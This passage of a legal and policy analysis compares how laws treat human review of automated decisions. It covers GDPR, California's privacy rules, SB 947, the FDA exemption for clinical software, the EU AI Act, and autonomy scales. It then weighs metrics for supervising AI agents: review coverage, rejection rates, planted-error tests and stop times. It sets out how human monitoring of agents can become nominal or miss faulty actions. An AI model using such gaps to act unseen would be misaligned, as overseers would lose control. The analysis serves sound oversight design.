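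The consequences of meeting the test have changed more. The UK has dropped its general prohibition on solely automated decisions, though it still restricts those that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, a company may automate a significant decision if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company unsure whether its reviewers do enough can provide these safeguards. Under a prohibition, it would have a much stronger reason to argue that its reviewers did enough, or to stage a review that made it look as if they did.

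### California's three-part test

California's privacy agency avoided the word "meaningful". Its rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
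2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Under the rules, a business that uses such technology for significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, must give notice before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

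A business can meet the first and third parts in advance by training its reviewers and giving them the power to disagree. The second depends on what a reviewer does in each case. A trained manager with full authority may read every file on Monday and none on Friday, in which case Friday's decisions count as automated under the rules and Monday's don't. Since notice has to come before use, the business has to decide whether to give it before knowing what its reviewers will do. The safest course is to give notice unless the business has good reason to trust its reviewers.

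The rules also leave out some decisions that software strongly influences. An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, for instance when its output is a key factor, but the agency dropped this in 2025. The rules now probably don't cover a bank whose trained staff analyse every application but nearly always follow the credit score. In the EU, however, SCHUFA suggests that the score could still be an automated decision.

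### The No Robo Bosses Act

California has a separate test for employers. The No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 (SB 947), which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September, prohibits them from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. It will apply from 1 July 2027. It does not cover hiring, for which New York City has its own law. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that no other US state has a prohibition like California's, and that Newsom vetoed a different version in 2025.

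The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), distinguishes three degrees of reliance. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Neither rule applies if the output plays a smaller part. The statute does not define "solely" or "primarily".

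A ban on relying "solely" on automated output clearly covers software that sends out dismissal letters by itself. It probably also covers dismissal after a manager approves the recommendation without reading it, because the employer has still relied only on the recommendation. This is not explicit in the text, however, and an employer could argue that the manager made the decision. "Primarily" is harder to apply, since most managers would struggle to say what share of a decision came from a score.

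To corroborate the decision, the human must use the data behind the output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The examples given are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The reviewer can therefore block the use of the output but not the dismissal itself, which the employer might still justify on other grounds.

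The word "or" in that provision leaves a large gap, because it lets a reviewer check the output against the same data that produced it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for 12 absences, but the worker's manager had approved eight of them as leave and recorded this in a separate file. A reviewer who opens only the attendance log can say that it supports the output. The statute does not require the reviewer to look for evidence in the worker's favour, and it sets no standard for the reviewer's training.

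The same review would fare differently under the other laws:

| What the reviewer does | GDPR and UK law | California's privacy rules | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | Solely automated | No human involvement | Probably prohibited |
| Checks only the attendance log | Probably solely automated | Probably no human involvement | Probably corroborated |
| Checks the log and the leave file, and can reject the output | Human involvement | Human involvement, if trained | Employer may not use the misleading output |

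Earlier versions of the bill required more. According to the California Legislature's *SB 947*, the March 2026 version required a human reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation" if an employer used an output even to "assist" in such a decision. A later analysis from the California Legislature shows that by June the duty applied only when the employer relied primarily on the output, but it still included the independent investigation. The final text requires corroboration instead. It also drops the March version's ban on using customer ratings as the only or primary input, a ban that would have addressed the practice for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber.

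Uber's drivers might not benefit from the Act in any case. Late amendments changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to deactivation, according to the digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). California law generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors if the company meets certain conditions, so closing a driver's account would probably not count as dismissing an employee.

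An employer that relied primarily on software must tell the employee so in a separate written notice, and must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the Act. This gives employers a reason to keep records of what their reviewers looked at. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and the legislature removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act.

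### The facts behind the tests

These laws and the guidance on them are worded differently, but they largely depend on the same few facts about the reviewer. Some of those facts are easier to establish from records than others.

| Fact | What records can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Which files the reviewer opened, and whether any contained something the software had not used | Whether the reviewer read them |
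| Competence | Training, experience and results on earlier cases | Whether the reviewer understood this case |
| Authority | System permissions, written instructions and past reversals | Whether managers discourage disagreement |
| Time | Caseload, and when the reviewer opened and closed each case | Whether the reviewer used the time |
| Actual influence | How often the reviewer changed the result, and the reasons given | Whether agreement came from judgment or habit |

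Authority is the easiest to check in advance. If the software has no button for rejecting a recommendation, or a written policy tells staff to follow it, an inspector can conclude that the review is nominal without watching anyone work. Having a reject button is weaker evidence that the review is real, because staff may know that using it will get them into trouble.

None of these texts sets a minimum time, but a requirement to analyse the relevant information implies one. A reviewer who closes 240 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of two minutes on each, which is not enough to read a personnel file and interview a witness. That average is good evidence against a company that says its reviewers do both. A longer average is weaker evidence that they do, because a case can stay open while the reviewer is doing something else.

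Actual influence matters most and is the hardest to establish. Frequent, well-explained reversals are strong evidence of it. Rare reversals may mean that the reviewer isn't paying attention or that the software is seldom wrong. Experiments on reviewers can help show which. A legislature should be wary of requiring a minimum reversal rate, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct decisions at random.

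A workable rule could therefore require a company to give reviewers authority and access to outside information before deployment, and treat the time they spend and how often they reverse decisions as evidence if someone later disputes a decision. This would exclude the clearest cases of nominal review without changing the company's legal position each time a reviewer performs poorly.

### Many small choices

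These laws work best when there is an identifiable decision, such as refusing a loan or dismissing an employee. An AI agent may affect someone through thousands of choices, none of which looks important.

The Amsterdam rulings suggest that a court can treat a continuing process as the decision. Metikoš lists the systems that Uber's and Ola's drivers wanted explained, including those that matched them with passengers, calculated fares and estimated the probability of fraud. The court granted most of the requests. Since it had limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions with significant effects, it must have thought that much of this activity qualified. A system that allocates every ride largely determines what a driver earns, even though any single ride hardly matters.

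If the whole process counts as the decision, human involvement is hard to define. An engineer who reviews the matching system's settings each month influences every driver's income without considering any driver individually. Such a review is unlikely to satisfy guidelines written for someone who can change a particular decision. Most agents that affect people continuously would then count as solely automated, even if a company managed them well overall.

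Suppose an agent searches 2,000 online profiles and gives a recruiter five names. The recruiter interviews all five carefully and chooses one. A human is really involved in deciding about those five people, but not in excluding the other 1,995. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the shortlist could itself be an automated decision, because it determines who has no chance of getting the job.

If the agent makes ten choices per profile and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, reviewing every choice would take about 167 hours, which is impractical. It would be more sensible to look at the effect on each person and ask whether someone examined their profile before the agent excluded them. Even at two minutes per profile, this would take about 67 hours, so most companies would probably accept that the shortlist was automated and comply with the duties that follow.

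That approach requires a record of everyone the agent considered, but such a record omits people the agent never found. If the agent searched for "team leader" and not "supervisor", it missed some qualified candidates, who won't appear in any log. A company can discover this only if it keeps the agent's search terms as well as its results, and even then it may not be able to identify the people affected.

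Under SB 947 there is always an identifiable final decision, but the agent may have produced the evidence for it. For example, an agent might assign a worker's shifts, set their targets, record missed targets, write warnings to their personnel file and then recommend dismissal. A manager who checks the recommendation against the file is comparing the agent's conclusion with the agent's own account of events. The Act allows this because it lists personnel files as supporting information. Requiring at least one piece of evidence that the agent neither wrote nor selected, such as a conversation with the worker, would make the check more independent, and an inspector could verify from the record that the requirement was met.

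## Using human review as an exemption or one factor among several: medical software and the EU AI Act

Laws on automated decisions about people mostly depend on what a reviewer did in a particular case. American law on medical software depends instead on whether a product lets a doctor check its advice, whether or not the doctor does so, and a developer can establish that before the product goes on sale. The EU AI Act gives human review less weight. Human review can help a company avoid the Act's "high-risk" category only in a few narrow situations, and elsewhere autonomy is one consideration among many.

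### The American exemption for software that advises doctors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and these include software for diagnosing or treating disease. Depending on the risk, a developer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

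1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results from a patient's record or published clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

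Human review cannot make up for failing one of the other conditions. Software that measures a suspected tumour on a scan is a device even if a radiologist checks every measurement, because it analyses an image. Software that works only from the radiologist's written findings may be exempt.

The reviewer must also be a licensed, registered or certified health professional. Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device, however clearly it explains its advice. A licence is a rough measure of competence, but relying on it means the FDA does not have to assess each reviewer.

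### What the doctor must be able to check

For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software uses, and describe in plain language how the developer built and tested it. The FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. Developers may take another approach if it lets a professional review the basis for the advice.

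In two of the FDA's examples, these details determine whether software is a device. Both products search a database of clinical studies using a patient's diagnosis and demographics, then rank FDA-authorised treatments. Neither is for urgent decisions. The first, which is not a device, ranks chemotherapy drugs, gives the doctor the full study reports, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The second ranks treatments for depression but provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches, so it is a device.

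A doctor who reads only the top line of each list would use the two products in the same way, but the products differ in what a more careful doctor could find out. Because a product's legal status depends on that difference, the developer knows the status before release, and an inspector can check it by opening the software. Under California's privacy rules, by contrast, a company's legal position can change because a manager stops reading files.

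The fourth condition is harder to meet with machine learning. In another example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information from the patient's record the algorithm considers, how the training cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

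Better labelling would solve the first two problems. The third is harder to solve for a product built on a large language model, which can write a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA accepts that software based on machine learning can be exempt, but its guidance sets no test for whether such an explanation is accurate.

### Urgent decisions and over-reliance

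Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. It also fails the third condition, because it gives a specific diagnosis instead of options to consider.

The FDA makes the same distinction between two versions of a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from medical information such as blood pressure and smoking history. It intends to enforce the device rules if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, but not if it estimates a patient's future risk in general.

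This rule uses the type of decision to estimate how much time a reviewer has, which is much easier than timing reviewers at work. But the estimate can be wrong for individual doctors. An oncologist may have days before choosing a cancer treatment but only a few minutes to review each patient's file. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the intended user will have "sufficient time and training".

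The FDA is concerned about urgency because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. According to the FDA, this bias increases when there is no time to consider other information.

The guidance supports this with a single 2004 conference paper on time-critical systems. Even if the paper is right about emergencies, it does not show that people with more time review advice properly. The drivers in the IIHS studies had enough time on an ordinary motorway but still became less attentive as they got used to the car. A doctor whose software has given good advice 200 times in a row may also stop opening the study reports.

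### What changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected the new version on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it added conditions arguably not in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They consider it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without asking for public comment.

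The FDA still reads the third condition as covering a list of options but not a specific instruction. However, it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

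Allowing software to give a single recommendation weakens a useful safeguard. A doctor has to think at least a little to choose from a list of five drugs, but can simply accept a single recommendation. The FDA expects a professional to review such recommendations and make the final decision, but nothing in the design makes them do so. The developer also has less legal protection than under the exemption, because its software is still legally a device and the FDA could enforce the rules later.

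The statute also has a safeguard that does not depend on human review. The US health secretary can, after giving notice and inviting comments, remove the exemption for a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. A legislature that exempts systems because of human review would do well to include a similar power in case the review fails.

### Autonomy in the AI Act's definition

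Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This resembles an oversight trigger, but it sets no minimum level of autonomy that separates risky systems from safe ones. The definition can cover both a spam filter and an agent that runs a company's payments, because each has some autonomy.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the definition of an AI system, and refer readers to separate guidelines from 2025. Those guidelines exclude systems that work entirely under manual human control, but a program has enough autonomy to qualify if it produces a prediction by itself from figures a clerk has typed in. In practice, the requirement that a system "infers" how to produce its output does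 more than the autonomy requirement to separate AI from ordinary software.

The Act's stricter duties depend mainly on a system's intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. According to the European Commission, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under this list, because adding a reviewer does not change what the system is for.

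The provider, which is the company that develops or commissions the system and markets it under its own name, sets the system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. But the European Commission would not let a provider rely on a disclaimer that its marketing contradicts. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for any office task and does not consistently exclude recruitment, the agent may be high-risk even if every customer supervises it closely.

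### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a purpose listed in Annex III if the system's task meets one of four conditions. The European Commission interprets all four narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

| Condition | Task that could qualify | Task that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the level applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
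| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing a result in a live case |
| Preparatory task | Finding the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in an individual case |

Human involvement matters here only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. The Commission warns that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

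Suppose software recommends refusing a housing benefit claim, and a caseworker reads the whole file before deciding. Even with this good oversight, the Commission considers a specific recommendation to play a decisive role in the decision, so the software's task is not preparatory. The American approach is almost the reverse, because it exempts some medical software that makes recommendations as long as a professional can check them. The chemotherapy tool could not use the EU exemption if it were high-risk as a medical device, because Article 6(3) does not apply to systems that are high-risk under the Act's separate rules for products.

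Only the third condition, on patterns in past decisions, mentions human review. The system must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". For example, an official refuses a benefit claim, and the system then reports that the office approved 18 of 20 similar claims. The official can reopen the file and change the decision, but the system cannot change it or propose a new assessment. The Commission expects a "proper" review to be meaningful and comprehensive, and to consider the system's result together with the elements of the original assessment, so the system must explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

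An advantage of having the official decide first is that the system's result cannot anchor the original decision. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants sometimes anchored on risk scores. The official has also written the decision down, so an inspector can see what the system's report changed. Because the condition concerns what the provider intends, the provider probably keeps its exemption even if one official is careless.

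### Profiling, paperwork and agents

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, for instance by evaluating their reliability, health or performance at work. This excludes most software that scores borrowers or ranks job applicants, however good the human review. A system that assesses the risk of a shipping container from its route and description does not profile anyone. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, unless the system draws conclusions about them.

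A system can also profile the reviewers. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them. It may meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A provider that wants the exemption can have its system report unusual decisions but should avoid having it rate the people who made them. However, an employer trying to find reviewers who approve everything would want those ratings.

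A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market. The Commission expects the document to describe the system's purpose and the listed use it falls under, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. National authorities can ask to see the document and can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

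The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. In July 2026 the European Union kept this duty but removed two items from the entry, including a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption. Outsiders can therefore see which condition a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies, which makes the claim harder to challenge without an authority's help.

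The exemption will rarely help the provider of an AI agent. Suppose one component of a recruitment agent collects CVs, another converts them to a standard format, and a third ranks the candidates. The first two could look like narrow procedural tasks on their own, but the European Commission would assess the linked components as one system, and the whole agent would be high-risk. This is partly to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

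### Autonomy as one factor among several

Elsewhere in the Act, autonomy is one factor the Commission weighs when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III. The Commission can add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. One of eleven criteria for judging that risk, quoted in *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, is how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. Others include how widely people use the system and what data it processes.

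Under Article 7, the Commission assesses a type of use in general, so a company does not have to measure its own oversight. Once the Commission has added a use to the list, a provider only has to compare its system's purpose with the list. The regulator therefore makes the difficult judgment about autonomy once, instead of thousands of companies each making it. However, that judgment may not suit a company whose supervision is much better or worse than usual.

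The Act also uses autonomy to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this decision as an overall assessment of criteria such as the number of users, the training data, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to.

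No single criterion is required for designation, but some may count for more than others. In its advice on AI agents, the European Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". Neither the annex nor the advice assigns weights to the criteria, so a provider cannot use them to predict whether its model will be designated.

"Autonomy" also has a different meaning in Annex XIII, which, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists it under benchmarks and evaluations of a model's capabilities. The Commission would therefore look at how much a model can do without help, not at how closely customers supervise it. Under Article 7, a human's power to override a system can count in the system's favour, but under Annex XIII, a model is no less autonomous because a customer approves every action of an agent built on it. This kind of autonomy is easier to establish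 in advance because evaluators can test a model before release, but, like capability generally, it is weaker evidence of danger in a particular use.

### Oversight as a duty, and when it applies

Article 14, by contrast, makes oversight a duty for systems that are already high-risk. Among other things, the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The FDA deals with the same problem by denying the exemption to software used for urgent decisions, whereas the EU requires precautions for all high-risk systems.

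Autonomy still affects how much Article 14 requires, because oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that acts for hours without approval needs stronger measures than a program that scores one application at a time.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities:

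| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered through product laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The exemption in Article 6(3) follows the first of these dates. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

A system already on the market when the duties start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale unchanged, even to new customers, without meeting Article 14. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

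The European Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore contest the narrow reading of Article 6(3), but it would have to rely on a document it wrote before the dispute began.

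### Choosing between the designs

Adding a competent reviewer has a different effect under each provision:

| Provision | Who applies it first | Effect of adding a competent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for medical software | Developer | None, unless the software also shows the basis for its advice |
| Article 6(3) exemption | Provider | Little, unless the system's own task is minor |
| Article 7 | Commission | The ability to override may count against listing a use |
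| Annex XIII | Commission | None, because the criterion concerns the model |
| Article 14 | Provider | Helps to meet the duty but does not remove it |

An exemption puts the burden of proof on the company, which suits cases where the company holds the evidence. The developer of the depression tool knows which studies are in its database and can show them to doctors. If the developer has lost track of them, it cannot support its claim to the exemption, and the software stays regulated. This is the right result because doctors could not check the advice either.

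However, the burden of proof matters only if someone asks for the proof. Neither the four American conditions nor the FDA's guidance requires a developer to tell the agency that it is relying on the exemption, so the FDA may first hear of a product after it has harmed someone. EU authorities can at least use registrations to decide where to look, although both systems let companies classify themselves at first.

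Treating autonomy as one factor among several avoids a sharp threshold, so a company gains little by adding a token reviewer. It also lets a regulator consider autonomy together with what a system can affect, so an agent with access to bank accounts can rank above a spam filter that acts with even less supervision. However, this approach makes it less certain which systems the duties will cover. That uncertainty is tolerable when duties begin only after a regulator's decision, as with a new entry in Annex III. It would be unfair to make companies weigh eleven criteria themselves and then penalise them for reaching a different answer from the regulator.

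The American exemption is the more useful model for a rule that companies must apply themselves, but it covers software that advises a person who then acts. If an agent orders a blood test by itself, the doctor can't review the order beforehand. A legislature could adapt the exemption by limiting it to agents that stop before specified actions and show a qualified person the basis for each one. An inspector could run the agent to check that it does so.

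The FDA's rule on urgent decisions would then need an equivalent for large numbers of decisions. If an agent sends one person 600 approval requests in an eight-hour day, that person has 48 seconds for each, including reading the evidence. Even if none of the decisions is urgent, the reviewer is as short of time as a doctor responding to an alarm, so the agent should not qualify for the exemption.

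## Measuring how much oversight a system has

A law that treats well-supervised systems differently needs a way to measure how much supervision a system gets. One approach is to rate the system's autonomy by the role its design gives the user. Another is to record what supervisors do and test how many errors they catch. The two approaches can give different results, because an agent designed for close supervision may get only nominal review.

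### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, which take their names from the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
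| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for certain actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can read its logs and switch it off |

The paper illustrates the levels with a request for a report on generative AI's economic impact. At level 1, the user searches the web and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent chooses its own sources and datasets, and asks the user only for passwords and to confirm the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. The model, its tools and the computer it runs on are the same at every level.

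This is why Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They accept that capability affects how much autonomy is sensible, but it does not determine how much an agent is given. A regulator therefore can't infer an agent's autonomy from its test scores.

An agent whose user is an "approver" has the second-highest level of autonomy, because most of its actions need no approval. The role names can mislead a lawyer, who might take "approver" to mean close supervision. Even a level 5 agent has an off-switch, so it might not count as autonomous under the EU's drone definition.

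The roles are also hard to apply. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, planned to use them in a survey of software developers. Participants in a three-person pilot found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The pilot was small, but a company's lawyers would probably have the same trouble.

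*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft of a proposal for banks, addresses nominal review by placing agents in one of five tiers based on evidence of what reviewers do. In the middle tier, a person approves every material action, and the approval log must show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they approve by reflex, the agent moves up a tier, even if its settings require approval. The draft does not set how many seconds or rejections separate real review from reflex, so a legislature that borrowed the idea would have to choose the numbers.

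### Whether autonomy comes in degrees

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject the idea of levels. An ordinary language model produces text and stops. In an agent, a program reads the model's text as a command, carries it out through an outside tool, gives the model the result and repeats these steps until some condition ends the loop. Osmond and Jego regard this as a difference in kind, which a scale of human presence hides. An agent with the right permissions can delete a database in front of its supervisor, which a chatbot cannot do even when nobody is watching. They would have regulators examine the tools and permissions that the developer gave the system.

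The best reply is to measure tools and supervision separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) does this with two five-level scales. One adapts Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy. The other measures "agency", meaning what the system can see and affect. It runs from summarising text that someone supplies to making payments and changing official records. The break that Osmond and Jego describe appears on the agency scale, but two agents with the same tools can still differ in how many of their actions must wait for a person.

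Osmond and Jego nearly concede this. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the resulting action, and a developer can put that step before every action, some actions or none. Their own definition of agentic AI also includes "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. A drafter can still use their objection by asking first whether a system can act through tools, and only then how closely people supervise it. A trigger meant for agents would then not cover an unsupervised chatbot that can only produce text.

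### What a company can record

A company can record at least five things about the supervision of an agent, and each can mislead.

| Measure | What a reassuring figure suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions reviewed | Few actions take effect unseen | The reviewed actions may be the harmless ones |
| Seconds per review | Reviewers had time to read | The request may have been open while the reviewer did something else |
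| Rejection rate | Reviewers are willing to disagree | They may be rejecting the wrong actions |
| Time needed to stop the system | Someone can cut harm short | The figure may leave out the time it takes to notice a problem |
| Share of actions that cannot be undone | Most mistakes are repairable | One such action may do more harm than all the others |

The share of actions reviewed depends heavily on what counts as an action. If an agent reads 900 files and makes 100 payments, a company that reviews every file read but none of the payments can report that it reviewed 90% of the agent's actions.

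The rejection rate is the most tempting measure because software records it automatically. But a low rate is ambiguous, as it is for reversals of automated decisions about people. If 1% of an agent's proposals are faulty, a perfect reviewer rejects 1%, but so does someone who rejects every hundredth proposal unread. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, concludes that a record of acceptances and rejections alone cannot distinguish real approval from rubber-stamping. A higher rate is not necessarily better. The survey cites a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues in which an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses made people rely on the model less overall, instead of helping them judge when to rely on it.

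The time needed to stop a system has to include the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds from when the agent starts working to when it stops. If a supervisor took a minute to notice and react, more than half of these turns would end before the supervisor could interrupt them, even if the stop button worked instantly.

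The share of actions that cannot be undone has to be measured separately because approving an action does not make it more reversible, as Safin and Balta point out. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating further agents, and treat releasing funds as irreversible. Judging by actions alone, they consider an agent that reads data without supervision less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

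None of the five measures shows whether a reviewer would recognise a bad action. A company can test this by planting errors. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting incorrect proposals among the real ones, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The count can be misleading if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones or if reviewers learn to spot the test.

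### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 1,200 actions a day. Two reviewers each have six hours a day to check them, and a sound review takes 90 seconds. Together they have 43,200 seconds, enough for 480 reviews, so review coverage is 40%.

Tests with planted errors show that the reviewers recognise 60% of the faulty actions they examine. If they choose actions at random and faults are evenly spread, the share of faulty actions they stop is:

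40% × 60% = 24%

If 25 of the day's actions are faulty, about 10 reach a reviewer, who stops 6 of them. The other 19 take effect.

The company could report full coverage by having the reviewers check all 1,200 actions in 36 seconds each. This would stop more faulty actions only if the reviewers still recognised more than 24% of the faults at that speed. If they recognised only 20%, they would stop 5 faulty actions instead of 6. A statute requiring a person to review every action could therefore leave people less safe than one that allowed 40% coverage.

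The number of faulty actions stopped depends heavily on which actions are reviewed. If a risk score puts 20 of the 25 faulty actions among the 480 that the reviewers see, they stop 12, or 48%. If a poor score selects only 5, they stop 3, or 12%. Coverage is 40% in both cases. Even perfect selection cannot raise the share stopped above 60%, because the reviewers catch only 60% of the faulty actions they review.

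Risk-based selection can also account for how much harm an action could do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its February study were irreversible. At that rate, the agent would propose about 10 irreversible actions a day, and the reviewers could check them all in 15 minutes. The percentage of faults they stop might hardly change, but they would have examined the faults that nobody could repair later.

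These results depend on an uncertain detection rate. If the 60% comes from a test in which reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The share of faults stopped under random selection would then be between about 19% and 29%. A legal threshold of 25% would be near the middle of that range, so the company could not tell whether it was above or below it without a much larger test.

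A company could plant errors at random among all 1,200 actions, not just those in the review queue, to avoid multiplying two estimates. The share of these errors that people stop would then reflect coverage, selection and attention together. The company would have to make sure its software intercepts the planted errors that nobody reviews.

Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A statutory minimum of 35% review would be too low for the first system and more than the second needed.

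### How people supervise agents in practice

Most available data concern programmers, who were early users of agents. Wu and colleagues cite developer surveys in which 31% of respondents used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

Anthropic's February study found that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. New users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether oversight appears to decline or improve with experience therefore depends on whether a regulator counts approvals or interruptions.

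Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and advises governments not to require approval of every action. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that advice. Its data show that users are active, but most of their interruptions were not about safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked developers why they stepped in. 65% chose that the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% chose that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Frequent intervention is therefore better evidence that users care about the work than that they would prevent harm.

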